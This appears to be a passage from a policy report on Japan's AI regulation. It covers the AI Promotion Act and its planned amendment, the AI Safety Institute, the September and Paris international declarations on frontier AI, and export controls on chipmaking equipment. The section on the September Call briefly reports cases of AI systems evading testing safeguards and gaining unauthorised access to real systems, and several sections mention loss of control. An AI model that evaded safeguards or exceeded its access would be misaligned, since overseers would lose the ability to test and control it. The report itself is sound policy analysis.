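Suppose that criminals use a foreign company's AI model to break into Japanese hospitals, and the government wants to see the company's safety tests. The company probably falls under the Act even without an office in Japan, since ministers told parliament that they expected it to apply to foreign businesses, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The case might then go like this:

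1. The Cabinet Office collects what it can about the attacks and analyses them under Article 16.
2. Officials ask the company for its test results, citing its duty to cooperate. If the request fails, the AI Strategy Headquarters can repeat it under Article 25.
3. The company refuses. Officials cannot search its offices, order it to hand over the results, fine it or suspend its service.
4. They can send the company written guidance and warn hospitals about the model. They might also name the company in public. FPF reports that Japanese news outlets expect this in serious cases, though the Act does not mention it.
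5. Other authorities can act if the company has broken another law, for example on data protection. The police can pursue the criminals.
6. If none of this is enough, the government can ask parliament for stronger powers.

In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act reported that some companies had declined to cooperate with an Article 16 investigation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a news report that quotes the group's outline at length. The group did not identify the companies or the investigation.

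Critics, including the LDP, had argued for some time that advice and publicity were too weak. The LDP had promoted the idea of an AI-friendly country two years before. The Miami Herald's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* reports that the party urged the government in April 2026 to consider adding penalties to the Act. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* reports that an LDP panel found that the existing rules lacked strong enforcement and wanted penalties for companies that ignored the guidelines.

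The government has answered that the Act supplements the criminal code and the laws governing particular industries. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that data protection, intellectual property, consumer protection and sector-specific rules still apply to AI. The Act is also meant to work through reputation. FPF thinks that the damage to a company's brand from being named as irresponsible could be a powerful deterrent in Japan.

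This reply is reasonable for harms that another law already covers, such as a leak of personal data. It is much weaker when a developer refuses to answer questions, because keeping safety tests private breaks no other law. Foreign developers also have less reason to worry about official disapproval, as under the Hiroshima code. The argument from reputation depends on publicity, but the working group did not name the companies that had refused.

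### The guidelines and the first Basic Plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters issued the guidelines required by Article 13 on 19 December 2025. They advise everyone who works with AI to match precautions to risks, involve the people affected, manage risks throughout a system's life and respond quickly when something changes. They also recommend specific practices for the government, businesses and the public. The law firm Clifford Chance points out in its briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that the guidelines do not define "appropriateness" or create binding obligations. METI and the communications ministry jointly issue separate, more detailed guidelines for AI businesses, last updated in March 2026.

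Four days later the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which had four policies: speeding up the use of AI, strengthening Japan's ability to develop it, leading on governance, and adapting society to it. White & Case describes how the draft budget for fiscal 2026 divided the money.

| Policy | Draft budget, fiscal 2026 (billion yen) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening AI development | 455.9 | 90.7% |
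| Speeding up the use of AI | 43.8 | 8.7% |
| Adapting society to AI | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| AI governance | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 502.7 | 100% |

Advice costs less than subsidies, so the shares exaggerate the difference in priority. But a government that planned to inspect companies would need much more than 1.1 billion yen.

### The July 2026 revision

The government had meant to revise the plan about once a year, but replaced it after less than seven months because a new generation of AI models could find and exploit unknown flaws in software with little human help. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* mentions Anthropic's Claude Mythos in particular. MLex's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* reports that the government announced a package of cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos and its rivals. The government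 published a draft of the new plan on 19 June.

The comment period on the draft AI Basic Plan lasted less than a week. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that this was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the December guidelines. The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July.

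*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) commits the government to inspecting its own critical systems with frontier AI, warning software vendors and critical infrastructure operators about new threats, and running Article 16 investigations "in a more agile manner". It also promises more staff and stronger functions for the AI Safety Institute. These tasks all fall to ministries and public bodies. The revision added no duties for companies, which the government still encourages to take "voluntary and proactive steps".

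But the government also committed to "proactively and continuously review" the AI Act, and One Asia Lawyers told clients in August that the current rules were transitional. The government had already shown it was willing to combine looser rules for AI with penalties elsewhere. In April it submitted a data protection bill that eased the use of personal data for AI development and introduced fines for businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). Parliament has since passed the bill.

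### Penalties for a few companies, fewer obstacles for the rest

The review moved quickly. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October 2026, discussed a draft on 11 November and circulated an outline a week later. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill, according to a report from the Japanese news agency Jiji in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government has not said when it will submit the bill to parliament.

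| | Act now in force | Amendment outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary | Compulsory for providers of highly capable AI |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Providers must report them |
| Requests for information | General duty to cooperate, without a penalty | Penalty for refusing |
| Government's response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and binding orders |
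| AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | Larger role, set out in law |

The working group calls its penalties "indirect": they would punish a company for failing to report or for defying government instructions, but not for building a dangerous model or neglecting safety. The group considered it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both. It limited the new duties to cases where people misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, or where AI behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption.

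The penalties may be modest. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year, but this account is second-hand, and the working group's own outline gave no amounts. For comparison, the working group's papers put the maximum fine for this type of model under the EU's AI Act at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum civil penalty under American state laws such as California's at one million dollars.

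Companies disagreed about the plan. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. It also wanted a report under the Hiroshima Process to count towards any legal reporting duty, which would give the voluntary framework some legal weight. Google opposed rigid rules and any duty that applied before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer in the SoftBank group, asked for narrow reporting requirements and warned that the burden would fall on domestic companies if foreign services escaped the rules.

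The working group accepted this last point. It wrote that the rules should cover foreign AI services as a matter of course once people in Japan use them to a certain extent. It also wanted Japan's rules to fit with those of other countries, and cited the EU's and California's laws as reasons to act. Japan is therefore turning to binding rules after others have done so, and on condition that foreign competitors face the same rules. This fits the explanation that Japan accepts limits when its rivals share them. However, most of the companies affected here would be foreign, which makes the rules easier for Japan to accept.

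In the same week, the government began work on removing rules that hold AI back. An expert panel on AI and digital reform met for the first time on 24 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). The panel is considering how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. It planned to meet again on 3 December and to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

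The two efforts are compatible. Most Japanese companies use AI that someone else built, and the panel could make that easier. The bill would burden the few companies whose models could help cause a disaster. The working group was also reluctant to impose the same duties on businesses that build a supplier's model into their own services.

### The AI Safety Institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States announced theirs. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that METI oversees, while the Cabinet Office coordinates policy on it across ministries. It has no statute of its own, and the AI Promotion Act does not mention it.

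Its job is mainly technical. In the July 2026 plan the government gives AISI responsibility for the technical evaluation of AI models, and lists its other work:

- drafting guidelines for safe development and use, including for AI agents
- evaluating frontier models for threats to national security, especially in cybersecurity
- collecting and sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents
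- helping to write international standards

The institute published two voluntary guides for companies in September 2024. The evaluation guide covers ten points to check, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy, security and robustness. The red-teaming guide explains how to plan the exercises, carry them out and act on the results.

The government accepts that the institute is too small. TIMEWELL, a Japanese AI consulting company, reports that in December 2025 the prime minister gave instructions to expand it towards a target of 200 staff. In the July plan, the government promised to fundamentally strengthen AISI's functions and recruit technical specialists, but gave no number of posts or budget. The 1.1 billion yen for governance in the 2026 draft budget suggests a modest scale, though AISI may also receive money through its host agency.

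AISI depends on developers for access to their models. No Japanese law requires a company to hand over a model before release, disclose how it trained the model, or fix a problem that evaluators find. The government hopes to learn more through the international network of AI safety institutes, where Japan exchanges views on evaluation with its American and British counterparts. Without a developer's help, AISI can still test whatever the public can use, which may be enough to find some dangers but reveals little about models that companies keep for internal use.

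The proposed amendment could change this somewhat. The working group wants the law to give AISI a larger role, and evaluators would have a stronger position if the government could order a company to supply information. But the group has not said what the larger role would include. The outline gives the government the power to issue recommendations and orders, so AISI would probably supply the technical findings on which officials act.

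### What either body could contribute to a chip limit

Neither the headquarters nor AISI has any written responsibility for hardware. A lawyer might stretch the Act's definition of AI-related technology to cover AI chips, since the functions it describes require them. Even then, the state could only use its existing powers to investigate and advise.

The Act and both sets of guidelines under it leave decisions about computing power to companies, and the July 2026 plan contains no compute threshold either. The working group's papers compare the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, with American state laws that apply from 10^26. The group's outline says that capability will determine which providers the Japanese rules cover, but the group has not set a figure.

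Even if Japan adopted one of these thresholds, it would measure the computation used to train a model rather than chip output. A chip that can do 10^15 calculations a second, and in practice manages 40% of that, completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Training a model with 10^26 calculations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At 10^25, it would take 2,900 chips for the same period. Officials would learn which developers had assembled large clusters, but not how many chips had left the factories, and a company could buy any number of chips without crossing the threshold.

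The headquarters would mainly help the government decide whether to cap chip output. A cap would divide the ministries, with METI concerned about toolmakers and the foreign ministry about Washington. All the ministers involved already sit in the headquarters under the prime minister, who could settle the dispute there. Enforcement would then fall largely to METI, which already licenses exports of chipmaking equipment.

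AISI could help measure how quickly better software weakens a cap on chip output. It could test new models and, if developers disclosed the computing power they used, estimate how much was now enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. An international body could then lower the cap accordingly. The law would have to require this disclosure, since companies might be reluctant to volunteer figures that could lead to a lower cap.

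The proposed penalties would do little to enforce a cap on AI chips, because they would apply to providers of AI services. A cap would require the companies that make chips, photoresist and chipmaking equipment to submit reports and undergo inspections. The government would need to amend its export control law or pass a new law to impose those duties.

The government's AI policy does not point towards a cap on AI chips either. In its July 2026 plan, the government promises to support research on frontier AI semiconductors and expand domestic chip production capacity. It also wants Japan to become "more indispensable than ever" in semiconductors, equipment and materials. A limit on the world's output of AI chips would conflict with the plan to expand production, even if the government became willing to write binding rules for AI developers.

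## The AI treaty and declarations Japan signed or left unsigned

In February 2025, seventeen days before its cabinet sent parliament an AI bill with no penalties, Japan signed a legally binding treaty on AI. In September 2026 its prime minister was not among the leaders who launched a call for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. In November Japan probably signed a milder declaration in Paris, although reports conflict. The treaty suggests that Japan does not refuse binding rules on principle, but the prime minister's absence from the September call makes it harder to conclude that Japan now supports international control.

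None of the three texts limits hardware, but each contains something a cap on AI chips would need, such as a legal duty, outside testing, verification or an international body that can respond to danger.

| | Council of Europe convention (2024) | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds states that ratify it | None | None |
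| Testing | States require it before first use "where appropriate" | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation under standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Serious incidents | States exchange useful information | Governments share reports | Companies and governments share reports and early warnings |
| International body | A conference of member states, which can make recommendations | States explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Signatories explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help |
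| Response to dangerous AI | Each state considers whether to ban certain uses | States convene when AI crosses capability thresholds | Developers install means of shutting a model down |
| Limit on chips or computing power | None | None | None |
| Japan | Signed on 11 February 2025 | Not on the list at launch | On the Dutch government's list of signatories |

### A binding treaty with a free choice of means

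Japan signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Japan is an observer and took part in negotiating the treaty. Canada signed on the same day as Japan, and the United States, Britain and the EU had signed on the first day, 5 September 2024.

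Signing a treaty of this kind does not yet oblige a state to carry it out. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The full duties begin only after the state ratifies the treaty and it is in force for that state. Japan's cabinet would normally need parliament's approval before ratifying. The Council of Europe's treaty office lists ratifications, so readers can check there whether Japan has ratified.

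A state that ratifies the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect seven principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. It must have a way to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to complain and obtain a remedy. The state must also have an independent body oversee how it meets these obligations, and report its progress to the other members within two years and periodically after that.

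These duties are legally binding, but the convention leaves most of the method to each state. The main choice is how to cover private companies. Every state must apply the principles to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose, and it must declare its choice. Japan could probably meet the second standard with the AI Promotion Act, its guidelines and its existing laws on data protection and liability.

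The convention also leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is largely exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore place few limits on a company that trained a very large model and kept it for its own research.

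The treaty's strongest clause requires each state to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each state decides this for itself and may conclude that it needs no ban. If other members think a government has fallen short, they can raise it at their conference and make recommendations, but they cannot impose a penalty. A government can also leave with a few months' notice.

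Japan's signature therefore disproves the strict version of the prediction from regulatory style, which says a government that prefers voluntary rules will not sign anything binding on AI. The signature is much weaker evidence about whether Japan would accept a quota, because the convention binds states to aims and lets each state choose how to pursue them. A limit on chip output would mainly be a number. Japanese officials could choose how to make companies comply with it, but they could not reinterpret it to suit national practice.

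### The September Call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a short statement on frontier AI. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The statement, which stands in full on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

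- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

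The last request comes closest to what a chip cap would require. Every proposal for a cap needs a body that can check what states and companies report, and the Call is the only one of the three texts that suggests one. That body would respond to what models can do rather than to how many chips exist, so it could start work without visiting a chip factory. The leaders asked states only to explore the idea.

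According to Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's announcement, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the Call at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Netherlands, as well as the president of the European Commission. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was not among them. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* on the technology site The Next Web, also listed Japan among the countries that had not joined, with the United States, China, Britain, France and India. The Call remains open to other leaders, so Japan could still join.

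This absence does not show that Japan refused to sign. Among the G7 countries, only Germany and Canada signed at the launch. Britain was not on the list, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. France was not on it either, and seven weeks later it hosted a meeting on the same subject. The published list does not show which governments the organisers approached or how long they had to decide.

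Several motives would fit Japan's actions at the time, but all of them are guesses. No Japanese law required testing before release. Japan also prefers to work through the G7, where it has more influence than it has over an open letter that others drafted. And it may not have wanted to ask the United Nations for a new institution while the United States stayed away.

The G7 did take up the subject a month later, when its digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report. The meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, which mentioned a high-level group of experts as one option. A chair's statement is a light commitment because it records what the chair took from the discussion and does not need every government's signature.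 An expert group inside the G7 would be easier for Japan to accept than an institution open to every UN member, because Japan would have a seat in it from the start.

### Whether Japan signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. Takaichi took part online. The meeting ended with a declaration, known as the Paris Call, that both governments and companies could sign.

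Sources disagree on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same six. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. However, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), published on the German-language site Sumikai on 11 November, reported that Takaichi had called for better regulation of AI but had not signed the final document.

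Timing probably explains most of the conflict. The Canadian office noted on its page that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the office was still updating the text. It last changed the page at about half past one in the morning of 10 November, Paris time, and the Dutch government posted its longer list later that morning. If each list was accurate when it appeared, Japan joined in the hours between them. The shorter list kept circulating. Stanciuc was still counting six countries that evening, and Ziegler may well have relied on the shorter list too. Both accounts may also be partly right, if Takaichi did not sign during the meeting but her government added Japan's name afterwards.

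The Dutch list includes Japan but leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that Canada and Stanciuc both list among the firms that signed. An official could have confused the company with the country, but that would not explain why the Dutch list also includes Britain and Sierra Leone.

*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), the Japanese news agency Jiji's report on the meeting, appeared before the Dutch list and does not mention whether Japan signed. Japan probably signed the declaration. The Dutch government took part in it, so its list is stronger evidence than a news report that may rest on an earlier version, though confirmation from Tokyo or Paris would be better than either.

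### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

The signatories say the Hiroshima Process, the September Call and a UN Security Council meeting on AI helped lay the groundwork for their declaration. Much of the rest of the declaration would have been familiar to Japan.

Governments, researchers and companies pledge to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results.

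This would give Japan's AI Safety Institute more work than it can easily manage. A Cabinet Office slide deck, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, quotes the ruling party's recommendation that the institute grow quickly from its current 30 people to 60, well short of Takaichi's target of 200. Even with 60 people, the institute would have to choose which models to test carefully.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life. National authorities would set or recognise these standards and oversee compliance, with support from independent evaluators. Governments also recognise that their laws need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and they promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

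The companies separately commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to supporting outside evaluation where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They will also install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Nine companies are on the Dutch list, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

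Finally, governments and companies commit to sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They would have their existing arrangements classify incidents the same way, and consider whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The Paris text is weaker than the September Call on two points. The September leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, while the Paris signatories ask for independent evaluation under whatever standards national authorities adopt. The September leaders also wanted states to explore an institution that could enable verification, while the Paris signatories consider only a mechanism for sharing reports. According to Stanciuc, the French centre CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

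The word "verification" appears in most versions of the Paris text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that need immediate results, beside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version has the same wording, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. Canada posted its page about an hour before the Élysée, so it may have used an earlier draft, in which case someone added the word on the last day. The text does not explain who would verify what, and the surrounding sentences concern AI models and the companies that build them. A government could support verification in this sense and still refuse to let foreign inspectors count wafers.

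Japan's planned amendment to the AI Promotion Act has the same two main elements as the Paris declaration, safety measures and incident reports, so signing would have committed the government to little that it was not already preparing. The amendment would leave AI development itself unregulated, whereas the Paris standards are supposed to cover a model's whole life. But each national authority decides which standards count, so Japan could sign without resolving this difference.

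### Signing without Washington

The Paris Call is a small test of the explanation that Japan follows the United States. The United States did not sign, although Scott Bessent, its Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. If the Dutch list is right, Japan signed anyway, as did Britain, another close American ally.

This should not count for much. Japan took on no legal duty, the largest obligations fell on companies, and three of the most important American developers had signed voluntarily. The American government had little reason to object, and Japan had little reason to fear that it would. A cap on AI chips would be different because the American government would have strong views on it and Japanese toolmakers depend on American customers and technology. Still, Japan joined a statement on the safety of frontier AI without waiting for American agreement, which would be surprising if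 the alliance alone explained its choices.

The lists also show that a missing signature means little. Five governments appear on both the September list and the Dutch Paris list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Germany, Singapore and Australia signed in September but are missing from the Paris list, though they are very unlikely to have objected to its milder text. The Netherlands is home to ASML and would have as much to lose from a chip cap as Japan. The Dutch government signed both texts and gave no sign of seeing them as a threat to ASML, which suggests that neither it nor the Japanese government would have read them as a step towards limiting hardware.

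### Which clauses Japan has accepted

The clauses that Japan has probably accepted leave the important decisions to national governments. Under the convention, Japan would choose how to deal with private companies and whether to ban anything. Under the Paris Call, its own authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. Japan has also accepted that governments should share information on serious incidents, which means they give up some control over bad news but not over policy.

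Japan has not agreed to mandatory testing before release, an international institution with a role in verification, or thresholds that would require states to convene if crossed. It may come to accept testing through its planned amendment, which would make safety measures compulsory for some providers. The institution fits less well with Japan's record, because an outside body with the power to verify would reduce the freedom Japan sought for each country in the Hiroshima Process.

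This matters for a chip cap, which could hardly work without such a body. If Japan's reluctance is about outside control, it would probably object more to the inspections than to the quota. But the evidence for that reluctance is thin. It is largely that Japan did not sign one open letter. France and Britain did not sign it either, and neither is known for avoiding binding rules on AI or weapons.

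### Takaichi on loss of control and innovation

In her remarks to the Paris meeting, Takaichi named two security problems with advanced AI, its use in cyberattacks and loss of control. She argued that countries have to cooperate because the effects cross borders. According to Jiji, she also called for deeper international discussion of how to promote innovation while dealing with risks.

The reference to loss of control matters because the researchers who propose a cap on AI chips base their case on the same danger. The concern was not entirely new for Japan, since the Hiroshima code lists similar dangers, but Takaichi had put more weight on growth earlier in the year. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, she called AI and digital technology an engine of global economic growth and said countries should address the risks and build a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Ministry of Foreign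 Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). In a February message to a summit in India, she had asked for an interoperable ecosystem that would minimise the risks of AI (Takaichi, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Her November remarks have the same structure. She presents risk as something governments can manage while development continues, and does not suggest that managing it might require less development. A supporter of a chip cap would agree with her about the danger but disagree about whether governments can always manage it while development continues.

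Takaichi also wants Japan to host the next stage of the discussion. In December 2025 she told government agencies to prepare an AI summit there as early as possible, according to Jiji's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. Officials and researchers from around the world would discuss subjects including the risks of AI. At the meeting where she gave that instruction, she said that AI would "dictate our national power" and that it was time for the government and the private sector to "launch a counteroffensive". In April 2026 Macron backed the idea of a summit. In Paris she repeated that Japan hoped to host one soon, but gave no date. She linked it to the "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's long-standing slogan for its regional diplomacy.

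Hosting a summit would again give Japan control of the agenda, as in 2023, and an interest in a text that many governments would sign. Hosts usually want the United States to attend and, if possible, China, which is a reason to favor broad principles over quotas, at least in the final declaration. The summit would also let other governments raise stricter proposals in Tokyo, where Japan would find it harder to stay silent than it did in September.

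### Japan's position on limits to chips, compute and training

The Paris clause on shutdown mechanisms comes closer to limiting training than anything else in the three texts. It would require developers to be able to stop a training run, but it sets no rules for when they should stop one and no limit on how large a run may be or how many may take place at once. It binds the companies that signed, not their governments. The declaration does not mention chips, data centres or computing power.

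Takaichi's remarks in Paris, as Jiji reported them, also do not mention limits on compute, chips or training. Ministers may have said more in parliament or at press conferences, where opposition members and journalists can ask about subjects that a prepared speech avoids. But the proposals for a cap have come from researchers, not governments, so ministers have had few occasions to accept or refuse one.

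The government's published plans give a better idea of its view of hardware, which is that Japan needs more of it. In its July 2026 plan, the government promised to expand domestic chip production. Japan and France also agreed a statement on AI in April. According to the foreign ministry's summary, *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*, they affirmed that both countries need to strengthen their own AI capabilities and that a stable, diverse and reliable AI supply chain is indispensable. On safety, they agreed to promote international governance along the lines of the Hiroshima Process.

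A supply chain could be stable and reliable under a cap, but a "diverse" one suggests more factories in more countries, including Japan, and a cap would tend to keep production where it already is. Japan would have to ask for a larger share of production than it now has, or give up part of its plan to become a producer of advanced chips again.

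## Export controls on chipmaking equipment, 2023 to 2026

On 23 May 2023, two days after the Hiroshima summit that led to the voluntary code for AI developers, Japan's economy ministry (METI) issued a binding rule on exports of chipmaking equipment. From 23 July, companies needed a licence to export 23 types of advanced machine, and exporting one without a licence became a crime. These machines help to make AI chips, so the government's preference for voluntary AI rules evidently did not extend to all AI-related hardware. The rule is weaker evidence about how Japan would treat a cap on AI chip output, because it controls where the machines go but does not limit how many are made.

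### American pressure and the 23 items

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone, and Chinese factories could still buy many comparable machines from Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes an American official who admitted soon afterwards that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later said she had to make sure China could not simply buy the same things from Japan, Korea or the Europeans.

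American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on export controls in January 2023 but published no text. Japan's list, announced in March, covered eleven types of machine for depositing thin films on wafers, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch controls in September.

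METI has since lengthened the list. In 2024 it added certain scanning electron microscopes, which chipmakers use to examine circuits, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest processors. It added about a dozen more chip-related items in 2025.

### A licence under a law from 1949

Japan imposed the 2023 controls without a vote in parliament because the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 already required a METI licence for goods whose export could threaten international peace and security. Under the Act, the cabinet lists the broad classes of goods in an order and METI sets the technical details in a ministerial ordinance. METI only had to consult the public and amend the ordinance, so Japan turned a private understanding into an enforceable duty in about six months.

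A sale to a Chinese factory now goes roughly like this:

1. The exporter compares the machine's specifications with the list.
2. If the machine is on it, the exporter applies to METI for a licence, with documents that identify the buyer, the factory and the intended use.
3. METI judges whether the buyer might use the machine for military purposes or pass it on to someone who would.
4. METI grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.

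An exporter who ignores the rule can go to prison or pay a fine, and METI can ban the company from exporting for up to three years.

Exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, for sales to 42 trusted countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. They need an individual licence for other destinations, including China.

The rule does not name China, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, then METI's minister, said the government had no particular country in mind. Japan had practical reasons to write it this way. Its export controls grew out of multilateral agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, which CSIS notes members agreed not to direct against any state or group of states. A list that applies to every destination is also easier to defend under world trade rules, and it gave Beijing less of a pretext to retaliate. But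 the trusted destinations include most large chipmaking economies apart from China, so the burden falls mainly on Chinese buyers.

Japan had used the same Act against South Korea, another American ally, four years earlier. In July 2019, during a dispute between the two countries, it began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, which South Korean chipmakers needed. It also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. The United States had not asked for these measures, so its alliance with Japan cannot explain every binding control Japan has placed on the chip supply chain.

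### Where Japan stopped short of the American rules

Japan adopted only part of the American system. The main difference is that the United States, under its foreign direct product rule, claims authority over goods made abroad if they depend on American technology, while Japan has no equivalent rule. CSIS compares the two countries' powers in detail.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to sell to China | Presumption of denial for controlled chips | No presumption of denial for the 23 items |
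| Controls on named buyers | Include Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and YMTC | Cover only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Unlisted goods for advanced chip factories in China | Need a licence | Need no licence unless they serve such weapons or a military use |
| Services for advanced chipmaking in China | Need a licence | Need no licence |
| Goods made abroad | Covered if they depend on American technology | Not covered |

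In February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, warned a Senate committee that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell items and services to China that their American competitors could not.

Washington cares most about the servicing of chipmaking machines, which need constant calibration, repair and new parts. Their makers keep engineers at customers' factories to do this work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Tokyo Electron and ASML can still service advanced machines in Chinese factories known to make leading-edge chips, while the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot. Japan therefore restricts sales of new machines but lets its companies maintain those already sold. According to ChinaTalk, allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing in China. Even if the typical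 share is much lower, the Japanese government had a commercial reason not to restrict servicing.

Chinese buyers used the almost four months between Japan's announcement and the start of enforcement to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, which CSIS cites, found that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan.

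Even on these terms, joining the controls in 2023 let Japan keep deciding which of its machines could be exported. In December 2024 the United States extended its authority to foreign-made equipment containing any American chip, which includes almost every modern machine. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. South Korea did not get an exemption, and CSIS suggests that it might earn one by adopting equivalent rules.

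### The MATCH Act

Many members of the US Congress want to end that arrangement. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allied suppliers a deadline to match American controls and impose those controls on them if they missed it. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 2 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), the sponsors wanted companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the tougher curbs that apply to their American competitors.

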